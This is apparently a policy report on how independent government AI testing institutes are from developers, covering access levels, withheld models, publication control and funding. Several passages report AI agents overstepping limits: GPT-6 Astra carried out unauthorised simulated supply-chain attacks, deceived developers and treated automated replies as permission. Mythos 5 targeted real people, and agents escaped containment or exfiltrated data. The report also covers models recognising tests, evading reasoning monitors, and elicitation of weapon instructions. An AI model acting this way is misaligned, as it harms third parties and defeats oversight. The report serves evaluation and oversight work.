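Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result may also not hold for governments, because Sunbird trained the models it tested and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. Their high ratings mean that no supplier could easily stop their work, but they are little evidence of whether a tester can stand up to a company that would prefer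 not to have its model examined.

### Ten institutes in three joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the second half of their study, Adan and colleagues examined what each member's government institute did in the three joint testing exercises the network had published.

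In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. In February 2025, Singapore led tests of two models in ten languages, with Japan as co-lead, and Britain led a cybersecurity strand. The July 2025 exercise dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya took on more of the design but gained no matching control of the infrastructure. In February 2025 its staff marked the models' Swahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Four institutes that were not leading the July exercise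 contributed substantially to its design, and only Kenya among them had no record of running a model.

Kenya did not control the scoring, although it was best placed to notice errors in Swahili. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and the disagreement was generally worst for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The study cannot show that Kenyan control would have prevented the errors.

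The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity evaluations in July 2025 and analysed the records, but the report does not mention it helping to design the evaluations. Canada, a wealthy country, is not recorded as running models in any of the exercises, so poverty does not explain the pattern either.

All of this evidence comes from documents, and a report may leave out what a junior partner did. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so 7 of the study's 29 records are blank. Documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models and could not, or agreed to specialise in something else. Twelve projects and ten institutes are too few for statistical conclusions, and the researchers did not publish how often their separate codings agreed. The pilot and the multilingual tests also used open-weight models, which no developer could have withheld. The study supports the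 claim that designing a test gives an institute limited independence if somebody else has to run it, but it does not show what happens when a developer objects.

### Six conditions

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. An independent tester would have to take over most of those decisions. AEF-1 adds a requirement for sufficient access, and PAAI adds one for the ability to continue.

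| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The tester chooses what to test | Can it start an evaluation of any model, for any danger within its remit, without the developer's agreement? |
| It gets the access the question requires | Did it receive all the access that it had specified in writing as necessary? |
| It controls method and interpretation | Can it change the tasks, the scoring or the conclusions without the developer's approval? |
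| It publishes without the developer's consent | Can it publish an unfavourable finding when the developer objects? |
| It has money and staff the developer cannot withdraw | If the developer stopped all funding, free computing and loans of staff tomorrow, could the tester finish the work? |
| It can continue from one model to the next | Does it have a secure right to equivalent access to the next model, whatever it reports about this one? |

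Meeting five of the conditions does not make up for failing the sixth, because a developer needs only one way to influence the tester. A tester with a generous budget and complete editorial freedom still cannot test a model if the company declines to supply it. Some conditions will be only partly met, and others will be impossible to assess because the contract is secret. Secrecy does not prove that a tester is dependent, but a tester that wants the public to believe it is independent should disclose the terms.

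The access condition depends on the question the test is meant to answer. Black-box access, which lets a tester only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, is enough to find out whether a released chatbot gives dangerous instructions when asked. Finding out whether a model is concealing an ability may take white-box access, which lets the tester inspect or alter the model's internal workings. Putting the requirements in writing stops either side from deciding afterwards that whatever access the tester received was sufficient. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it is hard to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, and that the two sides may disagree about whether a request is necessary. The access condition is not met if the developer settles those disagreements.

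A tester can control its methods and still listen to the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of merely confirming the company's, while giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors. The tester also has to keep its own records. If its notes stay on the developer's computers and the developer can delete them, the tester cannot recheck its conclusions or defend them in a dispute.

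The publication condition allows some secrecy. A government should not publish instructions for making a pathogen that a model produced during a test, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. Independence depends on who decides what to withhold. Under SecureBio's rules, the developer can identify confidential material but cannot hide a poor result, and a government tester could adopt the same rule.

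Continuity of access is the hardest condition to meet through a company's goodwill. Adan and colleagues found that none of the access programmes the African projects had relied on offered long-term access with automatic renewal, so researchers had to apply again each time. A government has more bargaining power than a university team, but it has the same problem when access is voluntary, because a company that cooperates fully now can still reconsider when its next model is ready.

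### Competence, neutrality and legal power

Independence is different from competence, though people often use "independent" as general praise for a tester. An independent tester may be bad at testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, lists "methodological independence" and additional expertise as separate benefits of outside assessment. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* also treats qualifications and independence as separate subjects. Much of the advice that governments have agreed on concerns competence. For example, UK AISI's account of the international network's discussions recommends describing each evaluation separately and reading transcripts to catch faulty results. A tester could follow all of that advice and still examine only the model that the developer had picked.

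Competence helps protect independence. Testers who cannot explain a strange result have to ask the company's engineers what it means, which may give the company control over the interpretation. But even a skilled tester is not independent if the company can block the report.

Neutrality concerns what a tester hopes to find. A campaign group that wants to ban AI could satisfy all six conditions by testing an open-weight model on its own computers, but readers would still have reason to check its work carefully. Governments have preferences too. According to NIST, the American centre takes part in the international network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims could affect which tests the centre considers worth running, even though they do not give any company control over a test.

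Private evaluators may have mixed loyalties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes AI Evaluator Forum members as closely tied both to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. An evaluator might be lenient with former colleagues at a developer, or raise an alarm too quickly because its donors fear catastrophe. Barring developers from paying evaluators would solve only part of this problem.

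Finally, a government can use the law to make a developer hand over what a tester needs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the Commission demand a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves), access to the computers that host it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. This power would help with the access and continuity conditions, but a timid regulator could still borrow the developer's own tests and accept the developer's reading of the results. Legal power isn't always necessary, since anyone can test an open-weight model without the company's help. For closed models, though, a tester probably can't be sure of access to the next one without a law or a contract that the developer cannot easily leave.

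### Three hard cases

A taxpayer-funded agency might test models with free credits from the developers. Suppose its planned tests would cost £3 million at normal prices and it has £1 million to spend on computing. Without the credits, it would have to drop two-thirds of the work, so it fails the money condition even though the developers give it no cash. If it had the full £3 million and took the credits only to save public money, it would pass. In both cases, the model may still run on the developer's computers. A larger budget alone would not remove that risk, which comes under access and continuity, because the developer could close the agency's account even if the agency paid its bills.

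METR, which tests AI models outside government, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens for its evaluations and research. Such gifts don't necessarily bias a tester, and they allow work it might otherwise be unable to afford. But a ban on payments that depend on findings would not fully prevent companies from using these gifts as leverage, because a company can give credits unconditionally one year and quietly decline to renew them if it dislikes the findings.

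A tester with complete access to a model, including its internal workings, would still fail the publication condition if its contract forbade it to publish without the developer's permission. Its work could still be valuable, because the company could fix the problems it found and the tester could warn ministers if the contract allowed that. If developers blocked all 16 bad reports in the earlier example of a good test, the clean reports would be as reliable as before, but the public would lose the warnings. Readers could treat silence as a bad sign only if they knew that the tester had examined the model and that it always published clean results. If a secrecy law prevented publication instead of the developer, the public would be just as badly informed, but the tester would still be independent of the company.

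The last agency satisfies all six conditions in its dealings with developers, but it answers to a minister who wants the country's leading AI company to succeed and gives the agency instructions to that end. Whether it is independent depends on the definition. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence, so the agency fails their standard. It also fails Adan and colleagues' definition, because the government supplies its resources and influences its findings. It could pass under the narrower definition, which concerns only the developer, because the minister might be acting on a sincere view of the national interest without any prompting from the company.

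But suppose the company dislikes a draft report and calls the minister, who then tells the agency to tone it down. The company has changed what the agency publishes, so the agency is no longer independent of it, even in the narrow sense. The contract between the agency and the company would not show this. Each of the six tests therefore has to cover anyone who acts at the company's request, including a minister.

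## Who decides what the tester may see and publish?

When governments test models by agreement with developers, the developers decide most of what the testers see. A company can supply the public version or one without safeguards, give access for a few days or several weeks, and make its engineers available or not. Each choice affects what an honest tester can conclude. The company can also supply nothing, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI.

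### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model cannot examine it rigorously. They see answers only to the questions they think of asking. They will probably miss an ability that appears only after an unusual prompt or some further training, but an attacker with more time may find it.

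*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box testing, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system itself behaves rather than how the company describes it. Testers can also ask the model new questions at any time, use the same method on models built in different ways, and run less risk of leaking secrets. These advantages don't contradict Casper and colleagues, because black-box access can be necessary for an informative audit without being sufficient.

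Charnock and Casper (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that testers need information about the model and enough time, and that outside evaluators often get little of either. They propose three access levels: black-box access with minimal information (AL1), partial ("grey-box") access with substantial information (AL2), and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). More access can reduce false negatives (hazards a test misses), but it also makes security harder and demands more of the tester's staff. In the earlier calculation, fewer false negatives would raise *d*, the share of hazardous models that a test detects. If a report were marked AL1, readers would know to give little weight to a finding of no hazards.

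In practice a tester may get a mixture of the following.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries to the public product | Whether the product gives dangerous help when asked | Whether a cleverer prompt would get more out of it |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do, or will attempt, when nothing blocks it | How much of this would get past the safeguards in ordinary use |
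| The model's written reasoning | Whether it noticed the test, misread an instruction or knew it was breaking a rule | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Further training | Whether modest effort brings out an ability the model refused to show or concealed | Whether a greater effort would bring out more |
| White-box access | Whether the model's internal activity fits its answers | What much of that activity means |
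| Company records and staff | How the company trained and monitors the model, and what its own tests found | Whether the records are complete |

A "version without safeguards" can mean two things. It can mean the same model with its classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, switched off. Developers also train models to refuse, and to remove that behavior they have to supply a different version of the model, often called helpful-only. This version is good for measuring ability, but the released model may behave differently because it was trained differently.

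The UK AI Security Institute has written that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can disable developers' filters to measure what a model can do without them. Even then, its tests establish only a lower limit on the model's abilities, as the institute stressed after Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Companies sometimes grant much more than black-box access, particularly when the work helps them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntary collaborations with UK AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards, and that both companies had provided deep access to their systems for this work. A company benefits directly when a friendly outsider finds a weakness in its safeguards, but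 benefits less from learning shortly before a launch that its model is too dangerous to sell.

Access to a company's records and staff matters most for dangers that arise inside the company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most outside evaluations have used an API, an online connection that lets one program send requests to another. Testers using an API learn little about how a developer monitors and contains the models it uses internally. No test of OpenAI's public products would have exposed the weak containment that let its agents reach Hugging Face.

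But access to records does not replace access to the model. When METR and Redwood Research investigated that attack, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could neither query the model involved nor examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could reconstruct the attack, but they couldn't test whether the same model would do it again in a slightly different situation.

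### The test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, illustrates what generous access can reveal. The institute tested the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off and all of its written reasoning visible.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) examined whether Astra would attack targets outside the agreed limits of a security test, as other AI agents had done that summer. The researchers used simulations, so no real systems were at risk. A second AI model ran each simulation and could return to an earlier point to try a different approach. Most scenarios opened with a summary of earlier work, like the one an agent receives when a long task outgrows its memory, so the researchers could place Astra in the middle of a long operation without running all of it. They used some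 scenarios for early testing and kept 90 others for the measurements.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried an unauthorised supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After the researchers tightened the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets elsewhere on the internet.

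Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval even though it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Someone who saw only the messages might have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding, but the written reasoning makes that explanation much less convincing.

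The 29.2% figure measures what the model attempts with its safeguards off, which a government needs to know because safeguards can fail. UK AISI said that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour had they been active. Estimating the danger from the version customers use would require a separate test with the safeguards on.

OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In UK AISI's test, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

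Both results can be correct. OpenAI simulated ordinary work, in which a model seldom has reason to attack anyone, while UK AISI built its scenarios around a kind of failure that had already happened. A company buying a coding assistant might reasonably care more about OpenAI's figures, but a government worried about uncontrolled attacks would want UK AISI's, which it would not have had if OpenAI had chosen all the tests.

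### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have behaved differently after detecting signs that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limitation in its own alignment tests.

Suppose a model would attack in 20% of real situations but never attacks when it recognises a test, and it recognises three tests out of four. Testers would then see attacks in only 5% of runs. Running the test a thousand more times would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

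Recognising a test can also have the opposite effect, since a model may attack because it thinks its victims are imaginary. This seemed a possible explanation for UK AISI's own incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation to test this explanation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

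They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that behaves badly after wrongly concluding that real people are imaginary is still dangerous. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified it by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

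Testers who can read a model's reasoning can at least set aside the runs in which it mentions being tested, but this works only if the model writes down that it has noticed the test. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers instructed them to. It saw no sign that the models encoded hidden reasoning in ordinary text, and its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, so they don't show that Astra conceals its reasoning in normal use. Still, the findings make it less reassuring when written reasoning contains nothing suspicious. White-box access might reveal that a model has recognised a test even if it never writes this down, which is one reason to want such access for tests of behaviour.

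### Time, notice and the right version

Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If a model misbehaves in a share *q* of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 29.2%, nine runs are enough. Testers need 47 runs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3%, and 299 for something that happens in 1% of runs. If each run took as long and cost as much as Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and take more than six months if done one at a time. Testers can run many copies at once, but only if the developer allows that much use, and somebody still has to check the results.

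Developers do not always give evaluators enough time to test. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of "razor-thin" deadlines that prevent evaluators from giving a confident assessment. UK AISI can work quickly when it has early access and its tests are ready. Its findings on Claude Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

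A new test can take months to build. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A tester that learns of a new ability only when the model arrives cannot build an equally elaborate test before launch. Testers may therefore gain more from a few months' notice of the next model's likely abilities than from an extra week with the model, although companies will be reluctant to share their plans.

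The tested version also has to match the one customers get. Developers often continue training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, and testers may receive a snapshot from some weeks earlier. UK AISI's alignment tests in autumn 2025, for example, included what it called a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a new review.

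A developer could help by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. But a tester who reaches the model through an API can't see which file is producing the answers, and the developer can alter the filters and instructions around a model without touching its weights. The tester can more simply repeat some of its tests on the public version and investigate any difference larger than chance would explain. This requires no permission beyond an ordinary customer account. But the public version will have its safeguards on, so the tester must also have run some of the original tests with safeguards on.

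### How UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1

Critics had long warned that companies could decline to take part. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned letting UK AISI test models only if companies agreed, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, so companies did sometimes voluntarily give testers early access. In January 2026, Charnock and Casper still complained mainly about limited access and short deadlines.

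In spring 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic for safety testing. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release.

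By then the American government had shown that it might interfere. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulty of separating foreign nationals from the rest. The restrictions were temporary.

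On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI had not tested the model, the first time it had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The *Financial Times* first reported the story. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relays an unconfirmed claim from an unnamed source that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, and notes that Anthropic declined to comment. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

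The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. The committee was probably the Commons Business and Trade Committee, whose chair had already complained to him on 7 September that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, though without mentioning Mythos (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. He added that the institute's "trusted relationships" still enabled it to test models representing major advances across the industry, Mint reported. The letter is good evidence that the institute lacked access and of what Anthropic told it, but it gives no reason for Anthropic's decision to keep the model within the United States.

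On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official, also unnamed, said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

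A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. Anonymous officials in both governments gave the same account, so the request was probably made, but none gave its wording or date on the record. It is less certain that the request explains the absence of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks before *Politico*'s story. The claim of a settled policy also seems inconsistent with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with that model first.

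On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters asked the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic to confirm the report but got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. His statement shows that the institute had access to some new models at that point, but not whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

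Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption, but that is the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that one withheld model might be a single decision and not a policy, which was a fair caution at the time but became less convincing after later reports. The damage was not permanent, since by 1 December UK AISI was publishing results for another new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. But Narayan had warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence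 of any outcome". A tester in that position fails the continuity condition even while every company cooperates.

### Who controls publication

Governments have disclosed the general purpose of their testing agreements but little about confidentiality, company review of drafts, or how either side can withdraw. Outsiders have to infer much of this from how the agreements work in practice.

The companies appear to have kept a wide right to withdraw. In their safety policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the British government praised their collaboration. It would probably have reacted differently if Anthropic had broken a firm promise to supply every model.

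UK AISI has more freedom to publish than this weak position might suggest. It reported that Astra attempted more unauthorised attacks than its predecessors while OpenAI was presenting the model as better aligned. OpenAI either could not stop the report or chose not to, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the agreement's terms. The difference will matter when a finding is a more serious threat to a company's sales. The institute also wants access to the next model, so it has to decide how far to strain those "trusted relationships".

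Other evaluators face similar pressure. Kalkar and colleagues observe that evaluations a developer has volunteered for can still come with limits on reporting, and that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of evaluators working inside companies. In the United States, the government's AI security framework is not public. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the left and right asked the Trump administration to release it. By then, the American testing centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on leading models.

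*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a rule much like SecureBio's, giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information from a draft. That would work for a government tester if the company also had a short deadline for its review. A developer that can delay a draft until after launch has something close to a veto over a warning meant to come before launch.

### Why developers hold back

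Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the product of very expensive training and can remove the model's safeguards, so each additional copy is another target. A tester who reads internal documents or talks to engineers may learn how a company trains its models, and might later work for a competitor. Successful tests can also produce hazardous information, such as a working method of attack. Less respectably, companies also worry that evaluators might find misconduct and expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity.

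UK AISI's July incident lends some support to the security worries. The agent had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but a developer could still reasonably ask for stronger containment before handing over its next model without filters. On 1 October, UK AISI described changes to its security. Weaker tests would be a poor remedy, and OpenAI and Anthropic also failed to contain models in their own evaluations that year.

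Testers could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, using its equipment, so that the model's weights never leave. The developer can vet the testers, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and check what they take out. It can also require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Banks and nuclear power stations already admit inspectors. But a developer that controls the room can watch which questions the testers ask and end the visit early. The agreement would have to fix the length of the visit in advance and let testers take away a record of their methods and results, with the developer's secrets removed.

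Tiered reports would handle hazardous information by giving the full findings to the developer and officials with security clearance, and giving the public a version without the dangerous details. Readers can understand that a model completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs without seeing the attack code. They also need to know which version the testers examined, for how long, with what access, and whether anyone removed something important from the report, none of which would help a criminal.

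Some requests for access will still be unreasonable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers grant any request for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the evaluator. Written reasons would make it easier to tell a real security problem from an inconvenient question. But they would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic kept within the United States, and a secure room might not have either. The American order in June also covered foreign nationals inside the country, so under a similar order a British tester could not have used the model even in a secure room in San Francisco.

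## What does a government need in order to test for itself?

An agency with full access to a model still needs its own people, computers and tests to examine it. Governments struggle to get these, and the easiest source is often the industry they are checking. Developers' former employees already know how to test models, and developers can donate more computing power than most agencies can buy.

### People who can get the most out of a model

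People skilled at elicitation are scarce. In spring 2026, four specialists at UK AISI tried to get a chatbot to explain how to produce anthrax. It refused their direct requests, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The Star, which carried this account from the *New York Times*, also reports that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. A less skilled team might have stopped after the first refusals and reported that the safeguards worked.

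Governments compete with developers for people who can test advanced AI. Developers have an advantage in training these people, since part of the skill comes from building models, and they don't tell UK AISI's researchers how they train their leading models. An agency can gain some of this knowledge by hiring people who used to work at a developer, as UK AISI has done.

A government also needs specialists in the dangers it is testing for. A model's instructions for growing a bacterium may read well but be wrong, and it takes a microbiologist to notice which step would fail. A chemist has to judge whether a detail is in every textbook or is the one most amateurs get stuck on. For network attacks, an agency needs people who have defended real company systems, or the simulated systems it builds will be too easy to break into. These experts depend on programmers to turn their knowledge into tests.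 In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising for a senior software engineer to join its chemical and biological team.

### Secret knowledge of threats

A government has classified knowledge of weapons, and of the people trying to build them, that a developer can't easily replace. The developer can hire a retired weapons scientist, but the scientist can't lawfully share classified information.

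Suppose a model correctly explains five of the six steps in making a nerve agent. How much this matters depends on which step it got wrong, and on whether any group known to the intelligence services has already mastered that step. A government tester with the right clearance could ask those services, whereas a developer's safety team would have to guess.

Britain gets this knowledge partly through its staff. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director earlier in 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The American centre runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government. According to NIST, they may take part in evaluations and regularly comment on them.

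Testers who use secret knowledge risk revealing it when the model runs on a company's computers, because the company can learn something from every question they send. For example, a list of very specific questions about one chemical would reveal what the government is worried about. Testers therefore need either a copy of the model inside a classified facility or staff at the company with security clearance. The American agreements allow classified testing, but outsiders can't check the results, and a developer may learn that its model has a problem without learning exactly what it is.

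### Computing and secure facilities

The UK AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in Britain's public research facilities. That figure is the value of machines it shares with other researchers, so it does not measure what the institute can spend. The institute can use such machines to run open-weight models, simulated company networks and the helper models that generate attacks or mark answers.

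A government agency can't run a closed model on a public supercomputer unless the developer hands over the weights, so a larger supercomputer would not end the agency's reliance on the developer's machines. Extra money for computing therefore does less for the agency's independence than the same money spent on staff or tests.

A government could ask to hold the weights itself, but it would then have to protect them from foreign intelligence services, and an agency that lost one company's model would probably never receive another. Its facilities also have to prevent AI agents from escaping, as UK AISI's July incident showed. In March 2026 the American centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined on methods of testing AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). If such methods become practical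 for large models, a government could test a model without holding its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

### Secret tests and their renewal

Test questions have to stay secret, because a model trained on them may reproduce memorised answers. On a hazard test, a leak can also make a model look safer than it is, if the developer has trained it to refuse the leaked questions. Suppose a model can answer half of a set of dangerous chemistry questions, including half of the fifth that has leaked. Memorising the leaked answers would raise its score from 50% to 60%, while refusing the leaked questions would lower its score to 40% without reducing its chemistry ability.

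A tester can look for both effects by reserving some questions that no model has received and comparing scores on them with scores on equally difficult old questions. With 300 questions in each set and scores near 50%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 percentage points. But testing a closed model sends the new questions to the developer's computers, so the tester can use them as unseen questions only once, unless the developer agrees not to keep them and the tester can trust that promise.

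NIST is building its own supply of secret test material. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

Even a test that never leaks becomes too easy as models improve. Ilott and Leung wrote that UK AISI's first collection of tests took thousands of hours to build. Zero Energy replaced The Last Ones for this reason, but OpenAI's newest models could already solve the new test when UK AISI published its first results. An agency therefore has to start building the next test while it is still using the current one. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls on Britain to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its abilities at the frontier.

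### What the three agencies have

Congress gave the American centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), members of the House noted that this came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, and asked for more funding.

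In June the House science committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. On 30 November WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* still gave the centre's allocation as about $10 million.

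The centre can't count on much help from its parent agency, NIST, which had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. The President asked Congress to reduce the agency's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million for fiscal 2027, according to budget slides NIST presented in June 2026.

UK AISI has much more money. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has about £66 million a year, so the £240 million probably covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give the period. If spread over three years, the new money would raise the yearly budget by about 60%.

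The EU AI Office has few testers among its 140 staff, a count that includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of them work in the unit that deals with AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of that unit has a technical background.

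| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $89 million (2026, UK AI Security Institute) | $10 million (fiscal 2026, FedScoop) | – |
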